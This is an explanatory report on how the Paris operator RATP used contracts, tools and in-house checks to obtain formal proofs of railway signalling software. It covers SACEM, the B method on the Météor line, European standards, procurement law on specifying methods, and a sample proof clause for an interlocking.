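# How railway operators required formal proof from signalling suppliers, and whether AI buyers could do the same

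## Signalling software, its buyers and what a formal proof shows

Railway signalling is the equipment that keeps trains from colliding and from running over points that lie in the wrong position. Mechanical levers did this work first, then electrical relays, and since the late 1970s computers have taken over a growing share of it. Since the late 1980s some railway operators, above all RATP, the state-owned company that runs the Paris metro, have asked for formal proof that the software in these computers is safe. A formal proof is a machine-checkable demonstration that a model or program has a stated property in every case its assumptions allow. The operators asked for it as customers, by writing requirements into tenders and having their own engineers check the work afterwards, so the practice is relevant to what buyers of AI systems could demand of their suppliers.

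### The equipment

An interlocking sets signals and points (the movable rails that send a train to one track or another) and prevents conflicting routes from being open at the same time. When a signaller asks for a route, the interlocking moves the points, locks them, and only then shows the driver a signal to proceed. It releases the track for other trains after the train has passed. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi et al., 2026) dates the first mechanical interlockings to 1843, the first relay ones to 1929 and the first computer-based ones to 1978.

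Automatic train protection (ATP) brakes a train that goes too fast or too far. Trackside equipment sends the train a movement authority, which is a limit on how far it may go. The on-board computer uses that limit to work out the highest speed at which the train could still stop in time from each position, and applies the emergency brake if the train goes faster. SACEM, the first computerised ATP in Paris, entered service on the RER A suburban line in 1989.

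Communications-based train control (CBTC) is a metro control system in which trains report their position by radio. Older signalling divides a line into fixed sections and treats a whole section as occupied when any part of a train is in it. Under CBTC, a trackside computer called a zone controller is responsible for one stretch of line. It uses the reported positions to send each train a movement authority that ends a safe distance behind the train in front, so trains can run closer together. A CBTC system includes ATP and often automatic driving, and it exchanges data with the interlocking.

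Suppliers reuse the same program on many lines. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the current European standard for railway software, defines generic software as software that fits many installations "purely by the provision of application-specific data". The rules for locking a route are the same everywhere, but each line has its own list of tracks, points and distances. This list can be very long. *HLL Tutorial by RATP* (Blanc and Ordioni, 2019) reports 150,000 lines of configuration data, written in the modelling language of RATP's proof tools, for the area of one of the five zone controllers on Line 5 of the Paris metro. If the data place a set of points on the wrong track section, even correct generic software will protect the wrong piece of railway. A buyer who hears that "the software is proved" therefore needs to ask whether the proof covered the generic software or the configuration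 data.

### Who does what in a purchase

In a metro such as Paris's, the operator runs the trains and usually buys the signalling too. On main lines the buyer is generally the infrastructure manager, the body that owns or runs the tracks, such as SNCF Réseau in France or Network Rail in Britain. A supplier such as Alstom or Siemens develops the system, validates it and writes the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe. A safety assessor independent of the developers judges whether that evidence is sufficient. A state authority then decides whether to let the system into service.

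According to Blanc and Ordioni, who worked in RATP's own assessment laboratory, the law requires the work of the assessor and the state authority, and RATP's safety policy adds a further assessment. The laboratory carries this out after the supplier's validation and before the line opens. The in-house checking for which RATP is known was therefore the company's choice.

An unsafe system puts passengers and staff at risk of physical harm. Chartier (2007), in *RATP safety approach for railway signalling systems*, lists collision and derailment among the events RATP must prevent, with signalling as the main protection against both. His main safety measure is to stop all trains and cut the traction power, so an operator that loses confidence in its signalling also loses its service. The operator may also have to keep the product for decades. Boulanger, in *Validation and Verification of METEOR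 safety software*, refers to maintaining such software for 40 years. No general rule divides the financial loss between operator and supplier. The first edition of the older software standard, CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2001), expressly left commercial issues to the contract.

### A proof small enough to follow

Take an interlocking with one route and one set of points. The program remembers two facts: whether the route is locked (r) and whether the points are moving (m). It runs in cycles. In each cycle it reads four signals and computes new values of r and m, both from the old ones:

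- next r = (request and not command and not m) or (r and not release)
- next m = (command and not r) or (m and not finished)

Here "request" is a call for the route, "command" is an order to move the points, "release" means that the train has cleared the route, and "finished" means that the points have stopped. The safety property is that r and m are never true together. Chartier gives a similar property from RATP's full-sized interlockings: a switch must not move if a train is moving towards it and the signal is green.

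The proof is by induction. First, the property holds at the start, when the route is free and the points are still, so r and m are both false. Second, if the property holds in one cycle, it holds in the next. Suppose r is true in the next cycle. This can happen in only two ways.

1. The program has just granted a request. Then there was no command and the points were not moving. The first half of the rule for m needs a command and the second half needs points already in motion, so the next m is false.
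2. The route was already locked and stays locked. Then r was true, so by assumption m was false. The first half of the rule for m needs r to be false and the second half needs m to be true, so again the next m is false.

Since the property holds at the start and every cycle passes it on, it holds for ever, whatever signals arrive and in whatever order.

Without "not command", the first rule becomes next r = (request and not m) or (r and not release). In the initial state, r and m are both false. If a request and a command then arrive in the same cycle, the request locks the route because the points are not moving yet, and the command starts the points because the route is not locked yet. One cycle later, r and m are both true, and the points are moving under a locked route. A proof tool returns this sequence, called a counterexample, and an engineer can replay it.

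A tester might well miss the fault. Suppose she tries a request alone, a command alone, a request while the points are moving and a command while the route is locked. The faulty program passes all four tests. Three combinations of r and m satisfy the property, and each can occur with any of the sixteen combinations of the four signals. That makes 48 cases, and the fault shows in only four. She could run all 48, but each further yes-or-no variable doubles the number, and a hundred such variables give about 10^30 combinations, which is too many to run.

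A tool can also fail to decide. Blanc and Ordioni sort results into proved, falsifiable and indeterminate, and their tutorial uses a counter to show how an indeterminate result arises. The counter runs from 0 to 10 and then returns to 0, in a memory cell that can hold numbers up to 15. Suppose an engineer asks the tool to prove that the counter never reads 12. The claim is true, but the second induction step fails because the property allows 11, and the number after 11 is 12. The counter never reaches 11, but the claim does not rule it out. The engineer has to add a lemma that the counter never exceeds 10, which the tool can prove by itself and then use. Finding the right lemmas for a real system is skilled work, and an indeterminate result on its own does not show whether the system is safe.

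Even a finished proof shows only that the stated property follows from the stated assumptions, not that either was well chosen. A program that never locked any route would satisfy "never r and m together" but be useless, so somebody still has to test that trains can run. The proof also concerns the variable m rather than the physical points, so if the sensor on the points is faulty, the train may derail even though the proof is valid. More broadly, CENELEC acknowledges in the introduction to its current standard that there is no known way to prove reasonably complex safety software free of faults, especially faults of specification and design.

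### The B method and model checking

With the B method, developers construct the proof as they write the program. They begin with a mathematical specification that consists of data, properties the data must always have, and operations that change the data. In the example, the data would be r and m, the property "never both", and the operations locking, releasing and moving. The developers then refine the specification in steps, each closer to executable code. At every step, a tool called Atelier B generates proof obligations, small statements that, once proved, together establish that each operation preserves the property and that each version does only what the previous one permits. The tool proves most of them automatically, and engineers prove the rest by hand. Jean-Raymond Abrial introduced the method in the early 1990s, and its best-known use became the driverless Météor line in Paris,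 which opened in 1998. The proof shows only that the software matches its specification. Ter Beek and colleagues, one of whom works for ClearSy, the company behind Atelier B, describe an Alstom zone controller for which the B development ensured this match but could not establish that the algorithm kept trains safe. For that, engineers needed a second model that linked the real positions of trains to the positions the software computed.

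Model checking starts from a design or program that already exists. An engineer gives the tool a finite model of the system and a property, and the tool searches the model's states for one that breaks the property. The version RATP uses turns the two induction steps into large logical formulas and looks for values that make either step fail. The supplier need not have developed the software in any special way, so a buyer can apply the technique after delivery. Chartier describes how RATP's engineers applied it to interlockings. They refined collision and derailment into 17 more precise properties, fitted these to the layout of one site, and ran a commercial proof engine on the interlocking as configured for that site. This checks the general rules and the configuration data together. On a large system the tool may never finish, because the number of states grows so fast with the system's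 size.

### What the European standards require

EN 50128, the European standard for signalling software, first appeared in 2001, with a second edition in 2011. CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, approved its successor, EN 50716, in October 2023. Countries must withdraw conflicting national standards by 30 October 2026. The standards sort software by safety integrity level (SIL), which rises with risk up to SIL 4, and tables in an annex grade development techniques for each level. In EN 50716 the grades for SIL 3 and SIL 4 are identical.

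Sources disagree about what these tables require. Ter Beek and colleagues write that EN 50128 listed formal methods, which include proof, as mandatory for the highest levels. *Systematic Evaluation and Usability Analysis of Formal Tools for Railway System Design* (2021) calls them "highly recommended", and *Software is infrastructure* (2025) says the standard "recommends" them. The trade site railwaysignalling.eu's *Formal methods in railway signalling systems* also treats them as recommended, and adds that EN 50128 prescribes no particular method.

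The standard's tables grade each technique as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended, no recommendation or not recommended. Machine learning is graded "not recommended" in EN 50716's table for software architecture. Under CENELEC's definition, a supplier may leave out a "highly recommended" technique if it records in writing why it used something else. Boulanger, of the French assessment body Certifer, reproduces tables from the final draft of the 2011 edition. In these, formal methods are highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4 for specifying requirements, architecture, design and modelling, but are never mandatory. The same tables do make modular design mandatory, and coding standards too at SIL 3 and 4. For requirements, a supplier had to pick at least one of four techniques, and could choose decision tables instead of formal methods. Ter Beek and colleagues themselves go on to call the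 2001 edition's position "a recommendation" that the 2011 edition confirmed, and if so, "mandatory" is the wrong word for both editions.

EN 50716 changes the layout of the rules more than their substance. The tables for requirements, architecture and design no longer list formal methods separately. Formal methods are now one of ten highly recommended kinds of modelling, and a supplier must use at least one of the ten, which can be a state diagram. Formal proof still has its own line in the table for checking software components, where it is also highly recommended. But CENELEC approves two combinations of techniques at SIL 3 and 4, and only one includes proof, along with testing and a measure of how much of the code the tests ran. The other replaces proof with static analysis, which means examining the code without running it, and design reviews count as static analysis. Testing is mandatory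 in both. Proof is also highly recommended for configuration data, but neither of the two combinations approved for that data includes it.

Suppliers helped keep such rules weak, at least in IEC 61508, the related general standard for safety electronics. According to *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020), major European companies repeatedly blocked attempts to make formal methods mandatory at SIL 4 in that standard.

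The approved combinations also limit what the independent assessor can insist on. Under EN 50716, when a supplier has used one of them, the assessor must accept the choice as valid and may check only whether the supplier applied it correctly. A supplier can therefore meet the standard for SIL 4 software without any formal proof, so a buyer who wants one has to ask for it.

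## Requiring a named method: SACEM and the Météor line

A buyer who wants formal proof can name the method in the contract. RATP did so in 1995, when it required its supplier to use the B method to develop the safety software for the new driverless line 14. It did this because of its experience with SACEM, the earlier train protection system on the RER A, where experts turned to proof only after ordinary validation had missed unsafe behaviour.

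### SACEM: proof after the tests had ended

Work on SACEM began in 1977, with the aim of cutting the interval between trains on the RER A from two and a half minutes to two. Dehbonei and Mejia (1994), in *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems*, call it the first French signalling system in which software played a major role in safety. Both worked for GEC-Alsthom, now Alstom, which took part in the project. The program had about 60,000 lines of Modula-2 code. It ran on a "coded" processor, which carries check codes with its data to detect its own hardware errors but cannot detect errors in the program itself.

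Bonvoisin (2016), who headed RATP's reliability and safety division, describes what happened next in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*. Tests on the line revealed unsafe behaviour after the validation stage had ended. Software experts then began proving the program by hand and found safety errors that the test campaigns had missed. The team corrected these errors before SACEM entered service in 1989.

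RATP staff give different counts of the errors. Blanc and Ordioni report more than ten unsafe scenarios, while Bonvoisin (2017) reports about 20 in *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, the slides for his paper. Dmitrieva (2014), in *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP*, counts ten unsafe bugs. One bug can cause several unsafe scenarios, which may explain part of the difference. All these counts are small for 60,000 lines of code, but each fault had survived a full validation.

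The experts used a technique devised by the computer scientist C.A.R. Hoare. For each piece of the program they wrote a pre-assertion, which states what is true before it runs, and a post-assertion, which states what must be true afterwards. They then had to show that every path through the code leads from the first to the second. Dehbonei and Mejia quote a typical safety rule for train protection: if the speed is above the maximum allowed, the emergency brake must be on. Suppose this rule is the post-assertion for a routine with a single line, "if speed > limit, apply the brake". The code has two paths. If the speed is above the limit, the routine applies the brake and the rule holds. Otherwise, the rule does not apply. If the programmer had written "if speed > limit + 5" by mistake, a train going 3 km/h too fast would take the second path with its brake off. The proof would fail there,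 even though tests at 10 km/h above and below the limit would both pass.

The method depends on the post-assertion being right. If somebody had put the same "+ 5" into the post-assertion, the proof would have succeeded and the train would still have been too fast. According to Dehbonei and Mejia, the certification authorities therefore asked for an extra check of the post-assertions. The team wrote a formal specification of the safety-critical modules after the fact and derived new post-assertions from it, which were more adequate and more complete than the old ones. Dehbonei and Mejia say the specification was in B, but in RATP's accounts it was in Z, an older notation. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who worked on the SACEM proof, later developed B from Z.

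It is not clear who first insisted on proof. Behm and colleagues write in their 1999 conference paper on Météor that RATP asked for it, whereas Dehbonei and Mejia name the certification authorities. Bonvoisin's slides give only "decision taken", without the name of whoever took it. The accounts may concern different steps. According to Dehbonei and Mejia, the hand proof was already part of validation and the authorities asked only for the further check of the post-assertions, so RATP could have demanded the proof and the authorities the check. Dehbonei and Mejia do not specify which authorities they mean, and French regulations did not require an independent safety assessor for urban railways until 2002.

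SACEM is therefore weak evidence that the customer drove formal proof in Paris. At least one supplier also went further without a contract from RATP. By 1994 GEC-Alsthom had developed three more systems fully in B, two for train protection and one for interlocking. *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) shows in its case list that one of them was for Calcutta, where RATP was not the operator.

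### RATP pays for the tool and imposes the method

RATP's initiative is clearer in the next project. Bonvoisin writes that the company funded the industrial version of Atelier B in 1993. In 1995 it imposed the B method on Matra Transport International, the French company that supplied line 14's train protection and later became part of Siemens. *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems*, a paper from ClearSy, describes B as "promoted and supported by RATP". Bonvoisin does not say how much RATP paid. His slides list the other partners as the national railway SNCF, the transport research institute INRETS, GEC-Alsthom and the software firm Steria, whose B business is now ClearSy.

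RATP's money was needed because the market offered few tools for B. Dehbonei and Mejia concluded from SACEM that nobody could use B in industry without proper tools, and for a long time they found none that performed well enough. GEC-Alsthom had to build its own, with a generator of proof obligations, an automatic and an interactive prover, and a translator into the programming language Ada. According to ter Beek and colleagues, Atelier B grew out of these tools. If so, RATP's funding helped to turn one supplier's private tools into a product that a competing supplier, Matra, could use. A buyer that had required B but left the tools to the market would probably have had only one serious candidate.

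RATP also committed to B early, before the method's standard reference, Abrial's *The B-Book*, had been published. Météor's engineers were already using B to build a driverless metro. The book appeared in 1996, a year after RATP had imposed B and three years after it had started to pay for the tool. This conflicts with the account in Bonvoisin's slides, according to which the decision rested on the "newly issued" book.

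### From the specification to generated Ada

Météor opened on 15 October 1998 with seven stations on 7.2 km of track. In automatic mode, its trains could run 85 seconds apart. The design also allowed for trains without automatic equipment, so the software had to locate trains that could not report their position.

Boulanger and his co-author Gallardo, who described the project for RATP in 2000, explain that the system used three kinds of computer: one for the whole line, one for each section of track, and one on board each equipped train. Sensors showed which stretches of track had a train on them. The software divided these stretches into shorter "virtual blocks" and calculated in every cycle which blocks might contain a train. The section computer used this to give each automatic train a target, a point that the train must not pass.

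Matra developed the safety software for each computer in five steps.

1. Engineers wrote a functional specification of the system and divided it among the computers.
2. They turned each part into a detailed document of software requirements.
3. They expressed these requirements as an abstract B model, including the properties that had to hold at all times.
4. They refined the model in stages until only a restricted form of B was left, close to an ordinary program.
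5. A tool translated this last version into Ada.

The proof covered only the third and fourth steps. Someone had to judge by other means whether the abstract model matched the intended meaning of the requirements document, and whether the requirements themselves were right.

The B model contained general statements about the configuration data rather than a description of line 14, and the proof took these statements as assumptions. Boulanger's slides give examples of properties the data had to satisfy, such as track sections linking up correctly along the line and routes agreeing with the positions of their points. The statements then became the specification for the tool that produced the data. Matra could therefore prove one program and use it in every section computer, provided each computer's data met the assumptions.

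The model consisted of 1,150 components with about 115,000 lines of B, and Atelier B generated 27,800 proof obligations from it. Matra proved them all. Ter Beek and colleagues report that 8.1% of them, about 2,250, required manual proof. For each of these, an engineer had to work out whether the automatic prover had failed because of its own limits or because of an error in the model, and then guide an interactive prover through the missing steps. The share can fall with experience. On the later shuttle at Roissy airport, engineers proved only 3.3% by hand.

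Boulanger and Gallardo count 150,000 lines of Ada in the program and its data together. Bonvoisin's slides describe all 150,000 lines as code generated from B, but some of them were data.

Matra's proofs allowed it to leave out some of the usual tests. Developers normally test each component separately (unit tests), then components together (integration tests), and finally the functions of the complete software. Since the proof already covered every input that the model allows, unit tests of proved code would have added little. Boulanger and Gallardo write that Matra validated the software with functional tests alone. Ter Beek and colleagues agree that Matra left out unit tests but say that it still ran integration tests. The two accounts may not conflict. Dehbonei and Mejia explain that in GEC-Alsthom's systems, proof covers the calls between B modules, but engineers must still check the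 interfaces to software written in other ways.

### What RATP's own checks found

RATP required more than Matra's proofs before it accepted the software. It carried out a second validation with different methods, so that the two were less likely to share a blind spot. Its engineers analysed the specifications, listed safety properties and built a separate simulation model for each safety function, because a single model of all the equipment would have been too big. They used the models to choose tests, ran the tests on Matra's real equipment in a simulated environment, and compared the results with the models' predictions. The validation used 23 models and more than 5,000 tests.

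Boulanger and Gallardo report 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and 110 anomalies in the safety software, across three versions and three applications. RATP made sure that Matra corrected every safety-critical anomaly before the final version was released.

These figures seem to conflict with the best-known claim about Météor, that nobody found a bug after the proofs, even in functional validation. Boulanger and Gallardo do not classify the 110 anomalies, so there is more than one way to reconcile the two. RATP was checking the software while Matra was still developing it, and some anomalies may come from versions that Matra had not finished proving. Others may have been cases where the program matched a specification that was itself wrong, which would not count as bugs if the word means only errors in translating the specification into code. The "no bugs" claim is credible if it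 means that the proved code did what its B specification demanded, but it is hard to reconcile with RATP's own record if it covers everything that was wrong with the safety software during the project.

The 400 criticisms are more instructive for a buyer than the number of anomalies. They concern the first two of Matra's five steps, where B gave no protection. The ratio of criticisms to anomalies means little, because the criticisms were of documents and the anomalies were in a program. But RATP clearly still had a lot to find, even though Matra used the method RATP had asked for and completed every proof.

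The configuration data had to be checked separately. RATP's engineers built a tool that reconstructed the description of the line from Matra's finished data and compared it with the original. This alone exposed "a great many errors", in Boulanger and Gallardo's words, though they give no number. A second check, of the data's safety properties, found real problems as well as some track layouts that nobody had planned for but that were acceptable.

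### "Never needed any modification"

Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that Météor's software "has never needed any modification" since the line entered service in 1998. Boulanger, who took part in RATP's validation, also says the line has run without problems since it opened. These claims are impressive, but they come from people who worked for the operator, which had paid for the tool and imposed the method, and neither man supports his claim with a log of faults or changes.

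Bonvoisin is discussing the train protection software that Matra developed in B, and his claim is best read as applying only to that software, not to its configuration data. RATP extended line 14 at both ends between 1998 and 2016, and each extension needs new data even if the generic program is unchanged. The absence of modifications is also only a rough measure of quality. An operator may tolerate a fault that causes unnecessary braking, because any change to approved safety software requires a new assessment.

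SACEM's record makes it harder still to credit the result to B. In the same paper, Bonvoisin reports that SACEM had shown no unsafe behaviour in 26 years of operation. Its developers wrote it by hand in Modula-2, and experts proved it only afterwards. So RATP claims a clean safety record both for software built with B and for software that experts repaired with the help of proof after it was written. Both systems also went through extensive testing. Their service history supports the view that proof together with independent checking works well. A buyer who names B is paying for proof that begins with the first line of the model, and this history provides little evidence on whether that is necessary.

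The 2016 statement cannot be assumed to apply to the present line. Blanc and Ordioni's 2019 overview of the software on RATP's lines appears to list 500,000 lines of B for line 14, more than four times the original 115,000. They do not explain the difference. They may have counted differently, but a gap that large suggests that the program had grown a great deal or been replaced. RATP extended the line further in 2024, to Saint-Denis and Orly airport.

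### What naming a method gains and costs

The best argument for naming a method is that it settles how the supplier must prove its software safe before any code is written. A supplier that must use B has to state its safety properties at the start, so errors against them come up while they are still easy to correct. On SACEM, they came up after validation, as the opening approached. The buyer also knows what evidence to expect. If a contract requires only "proof", the two sides can disagree about what counts, whereas Atelier B produces a list of proof obligations, which leaves little room to dispute whether all of them have been proved. The buyer's engineers also need to learn only one notation.

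Suppliers' accounts suggest that cost is a weaker objection than it first appears. After taking over Matra's business, Siemens concluded from a project in New York that development with B cost less overall than conventional development, from specification through to certification. Ter Beek and colleagues report this conclusion but give no figures. Siemens also already had experience from Météor, trained staff and reusable models, so the costs would be different for a supplier starting from nothing.

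Requiring a named method also places demands on the buyer. RATP helped pay for a tool that its suppliers would use, and it needed staff who could follow their work. Bonvoisin admits that people skilled in formal methods were rather difficult to find until the mid-2000s. He considers the problem solved, since universities now teach the subject and specialised firms such as ClearSy, Systerel and Prover Technology hire out experts. Yet his slides still list "rare skills" among the usual drawbacks, and three years after his paper, Blanc and Ordioni warned that proof demands "sharp proof engineering skills". In other industries, where no buyer like RATP sustained demand, the use of B for software has declined in recent years. Ter Beek and colleagues list the expertise it requires and the effort of proving every obligation among the main difficulties.

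A named method also has to suit the product. When RATP began to renew its interlockings in 2001, it tried modelling their principles in B and judged the approach not fully adequate. B was too far from what signalling engineers knew, and no supplier developed computer-based interlockings with it. Requiring B had worked for train protection, but it would have left RATP without a bidder for interlockings. RATP turned to model checking instead.

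The most serious drawback is dependence on a few firms. At the start of the 2000s, when RATP was preparing to modernise much of the metro, only two signalling suppliers used B: Alstom and Siemens. Alstom's predecessor had worked with the method since SACEM, and Siemens had acquired it along with Matra. By then RATP had paid for the tool and shown on a famous line that the method worked, but no third supplier had adopted it. A buyer that may have to maintain the product for decades is in a weak position to negotiate price or changes when it has only two possible suppliers and the tool comes from a single company. Requiring B also conflicted with European procurement rules on open competition, so RATP had to stop requiring it.

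## Writing a proof requirement that procurement law allows

After RATP stopped requiring B outright, it still named the method in its tenders. A new clause required the supplier to demonstrate the safety level of its software with B or with "another method should it present an equivalent proving capacity", and the tenderer had to show the equivalence. This wording is close to what European law requires of a buyer that names a product or a process. Yet two RATP engineers report that the clause had to be removed, and accounts from RATP staff differ slightly.

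### What became of the clause

Bonvoisin's 2016 paper presents the clause as the wording RATP used in the early 2000s to solve the legal problem. Blanc and Ordioni quote the same wording in 2019 but say it "had to be removed" because the rules required balanced competition. Dmitrieva, speaking in Toulouse in October 2014, argued that forcing formal methods on suppliers would favour some of them, and that RATP was therefore "only allowed to encourage" proof.

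RATP most likely used the clause from the early 2000s, dropped it at an unknown date before Dmitrieva's talk, and relied on encouragement after that. Chartier reported in 2007 that RATP was already trying out proof on an interlocking developed without B, so RATP may have dropped the clause by then, or the clause may not have been producing proofs. RATP may also never have used the clause for interlockings, which Dmitrieva gives as her example of encouragement. None of these engineers names a tender that contained the clause, a supplier that complained about it or a court that ruled against it, so RATP may have dropped it simply on its own lawyers' advice.

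The suppliers' choices are better documented. Some turned to SCADE, a graphical tool for designing control software, or to Petri nets, which are diagrams of states and the transitions between them. Bonvoisin calls these methods semi-formal because their models allow automatic checks and code generation but do not include proof. Chartier says SCADE was popular because it cut development costs and helped signalling specialists and software engineers understand each other. Bonvoisin's slides list six train-control systems or subsystems that followed Météor between 2010 and 2014, three developed in B and three in SCADE. All the interlockings he lists used Petri nets.

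Bonvoisin does not blame procurement law alone for this. He also points to EN 50128, which left suppliers free to rely wholly on tests.

### What the European rules allow

The European Union's *Directive 2014/25/EU* governs purchasing by utilities, including transport operators such as RATP. Its predecessor, Directive 2004/17/EC, dates from 31 March 2004, so it cannot be what stopped RATP from ordering B at the very start of the 2000s, when a 1993 directive still applied. The 2004 directive would have governed RATP's tenders for most of the period in which the clause disappeared, and its Article 34 was close to the present rules.

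Those rules are in Article 60, headed *Technical specifications*. A buyer may describe what it wants in terms of performance or function, if the description is precise enough for suppliers to know what they are bidding for. It may instead refer to standards, if it adds the words "or equivalent", or combine the two approaches. It may also specify a method of production, even one that leaves no trace in the finished product, if the method is linked to the subject of the contract and proportionate to the contract's value and aims. A requirement about how a supplier develops software is therefore not unlawful in itself.

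Specifications must give suppliers equal access and must not create "unjustified obstacles" to competition. A buyer may not refer to a process that characterises one firm's products if this favours or eliminates certain firms, unless the subject of the contract justifies it. A buyer may also make such a reference if it cannot otherwise describe its need precisely enough, but it must then add "or equivalent".

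The tenderer must show equivalence. If the buyer has referred to a standard, it may not reject a tender if the tenderer proves "by any appropriate means" that another solution meets the standard's requirements equally well. If the buyer has set a performance requirement, it may not reject a product that complies with a European standard addressing that requirement, but the tenderer must prove that the product meets the requirement. French Business Law's *Article R2111-11 of the French Public procurement code* gives the same two rules in French law.

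The rule on performance requirements can let a supplier avoid giving proof. RATP's clause asked for a demonstration of "the adequate safety level". A supplier could answer that EN 50128 already addressed safety levels, that its software complied, and that the standard did not require proof. To prevent this, a buyer has to ask for something the standard does not provide, such as a demonstration that a listed property holds for every possible input.

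In some other markets, a buyer could require formal methods by citing the standard. According to ClearSy's *Formal Methods for Safety Critical Systems* (2024), the top levels of the Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, require them.

### Whether RATP could have demanded proof without naming B

RATP almost certainly could not lawfully require suppliers to use the B method when only Alstom and Siemens used it. It is less clear that RATP also had to give up requiring formal proof by a method of the supplier's choice.

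Dmitrieva's argument rests on the effect of the demand rather than its wording. In 2001, a tender that asked for "formal proof by any method" would have suited the same two firms as one that asked for B. The 2004 directive supported this cautious reading more than the current 2014 directive does. It restricted references to any "particular process" that favoured or eliminated certain firms, whereas the 2014 directive restricts only references to a process characteristic of one firm's products. The clause was also weak because the law allows a buyer to name a process and add "or equivalent" only when it cannot describe its need in another way, and RATP could have listed the properties it wanted proved. That weakness is a reason to remove B from the clause while keeping the demand for proof.

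*From Belgian Sewers to Bulgarian Kerbstones*, by the law firm Anthony Collins, discusses two recent European cases about much simpler products. In the first, about Belgian sewage pipes, the duty to accept equivalents covered the material of the pipes as well as their make. In the second, the Bulgarian municipality of Pleven had cited specific standards for kerbstones and fibre-optic cables without adding "or equivalent", and the body that administered its EU funding reduced the grant. If the duty covers what a pipe is made of, it probably also covers how a supplier develops software. But RATP's clause accepted equivalents, so neither case suggests that it was unlawful.

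A buyer could also defend a neutral demand as justified. Article 60 prohibits only unjustified obstacles, and RATP had a good justification in SACEM, where proof had exposed dangerous faults that a full validation had missed. But a losing bidder could have replied that SIL 4 systems developed without proof were in service elsewhere. Nobody seems to have tested this in court. RATP may have cared more about avoiding a lawsuit in the middle of a metro renewal than about its chances of winning one.

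The case for caution weakened over time. By about 2012, Ansaldo and Thales had also delivered systems to RATP with formal proof in their safety cases, although neither had used B. A proof requirement that would have left two plausible bidders in 2001 would by then have left four. Whether such a requirement is an unjustified obstacle therefore depends partly on what suppliers can do, which a buyer can change.

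### What a buyer can ask for instead

The most direct option is for the buyer to list the properties that the supplier must prove about the delivered software, and to let the supplier choose the method. The buyer then does not have to decide what counts as "equivalent proving capacity". Without such a list, a bidder that uses B and a bidder that uses a model checker would prove different things, and they could argue for months about whether the two proofs are equivalent.

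A demand for a result can fail because too few firms bid or their prices are too high, which the buyer will notice. It can also fail unnoticed if the proof depends on an assumption that does not hold. For example, the faulty interlocking from the beginning of this report locks a route and starts its points moving if a request and a command arrive in the same cycle. If the supplier adds the assumption that the two never arrive together, the faulty program passes the proof, and its certificate looks exactly like a correct program's. Only the list of assumptions reveals the problem, so the buyer must receive that list and find out who guarantees each item.

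A buyer can also accept tenders without proof but give extra points to those that include it. This excludes nobody, but price can easily outweigh the points. The award notice *RER B* (2024), published on TED, the EU's online journal of public tenders, shows that RATP gave price a weight of 60% and the technical part 10% in a small purchase of signal-box control systems. Suppose a buyer gave all ten technical points to proof, and scored price by giving 60 points to the cheapest bid and proportionally fewer to the others. A €10 million bid without proof would earn 60 points. A €12 million bid with proof would also earn 60, with 50 for price and ten for proof. If the other scores were equal, the bidder with proof would lose if it charged over 20% more. If proof earned only five points, that limit would fall to just over 9%.

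The buyer can see this failure in the score sheet, but by then it may have to award the contract to a supplier that has promised no proof. A supplier may also win points for promising a proof and then deliver only part of it, unless the contract makes the promise binding.

RATP commissioned a proof tool, Prover Certifier, and gave it to Ansaldo and Thales to make proof easier for them. Bonvoisin explains that the proof had to work without changing how each supplier usually developed software. This makes the requirement easier to meet for firms that have never used B, which answers part of the legal objection. But giving a supplier a free tool does not oblige the supplier to use it, and the buyer pays for the tool and takes some of the blame if it is wrong. The tool must also be able to read the supplier's software. Blanc and Ordioni warn that their translators for the programming languages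 C and Ada are hard to use on handwritten code.

Bonvoisin's slides show how a buyer would notice that suppliers were not doing the proof themselves. For each system, he records whether proof was part of the safety case or of RATP's own assessment. The SCADE-based controller of 2010 and all the interlockings had proof in the safety case. For two SCADE-based systems from 2013 and 2014, proof appears only in RATP's assessment, so RATP had to do the work. He does not explain whether their suppliers had declined the tool or never received it.

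That work requires access to the supplier's source code and models, which a buyer can ask for even if it doesn't ask the supplier for a proof. Under Article 60, specifications may state whether the supplier must transfer intellectual property rights. A right to inspect and analyse the software is a smaller demand, and any supplier can meet it whatever method it uses, so this option is the easiest to defend in law. It also leaves the most work to the buyer, which needs engineers who can build the proof. If the engineers receive the code late, they will find faults close to the opening date.

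A buyer's access can also be too narrow if it covers only code. OCTYS, RATP's design for CBTC, allows equipment from one supplier to replace another's, and RATP wrote the basic specification for OCTYS jointly with the suppliers. Bonvoisin reports that some of the specification's safety constraints rested only on expert review, with no document to justify them, because the suppliers were keeping industrial secrets from each other. He feared that suppliers on later projects would misinterpret these constraints, and in 2016 RATP launched a project with ClearSy and Siemens to examine them formally. Access to each supplier's code would not have solved this problem, because RATP lacked the reasoning behind the constraints.

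A right to inspect software does not let the buyer take it to another firm. RATP's computer-based interlockings ran on proprietary software tied to one supplier, and Bonvoisin gives this as one reason RATP reconsidered the technology after the first contract. SNCF Réseau later tried to avoid such dependence with its ARGOS interlockings. It bought them through an innovation partnership, in which the buyer pays for development as well as for the product.

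These options work better together. Access rights let the buyer check a proof that the supplier has delivered, and a shared tool increases the number of firms that can deliver one. Points are best kept for extras, such as proof of additional properties. If a proof the buyer needs only earns points, a supplier could omit it and still win with a lower price.

### A sample clause for an interlocking

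The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any RATP tender. Its first two properties adapt examples from Dmitrieva. She starts with a simple rule that the interlocking must not command points while a train occupies the zone before the signal, then narrows it to cases where the signal is green or a timer is running. This is presumably because points can move safely ahead of a train waiting at a red signal, so a sound interlocking would fail its proof under the simple rule.

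1. Result. The Supplier shall prove that the delivered software, together with the configuration data for the site, satisfies properties A, B and C for every sequence of inputs that Annex 1 allows. The Supplier may choose the method.
   - A: The interlocking never commands a set of points while a train occupies it.
   - B: The interlocking never commands a set of points while a train is approaching the signal that protects it. A train is approaching if it occupies the approach zone and the signal is green or its release timer is running.
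   - C: The interlocking never locks two conflicting routes at the same time.
2. Assumptions. Annex 1 shall list every assumption about equipment, staff and data on which the proof relies, and shall state who checks each one and how. The Supplier may add an assumption only with the Buyer's written consent.
3. Equivalent evidence. A Tenderer that offers evidence other than a machine-checkable proof shall show in its tender that this evidence covers every input sequence allowed by Annex 1 and applies to the delivered code and data.
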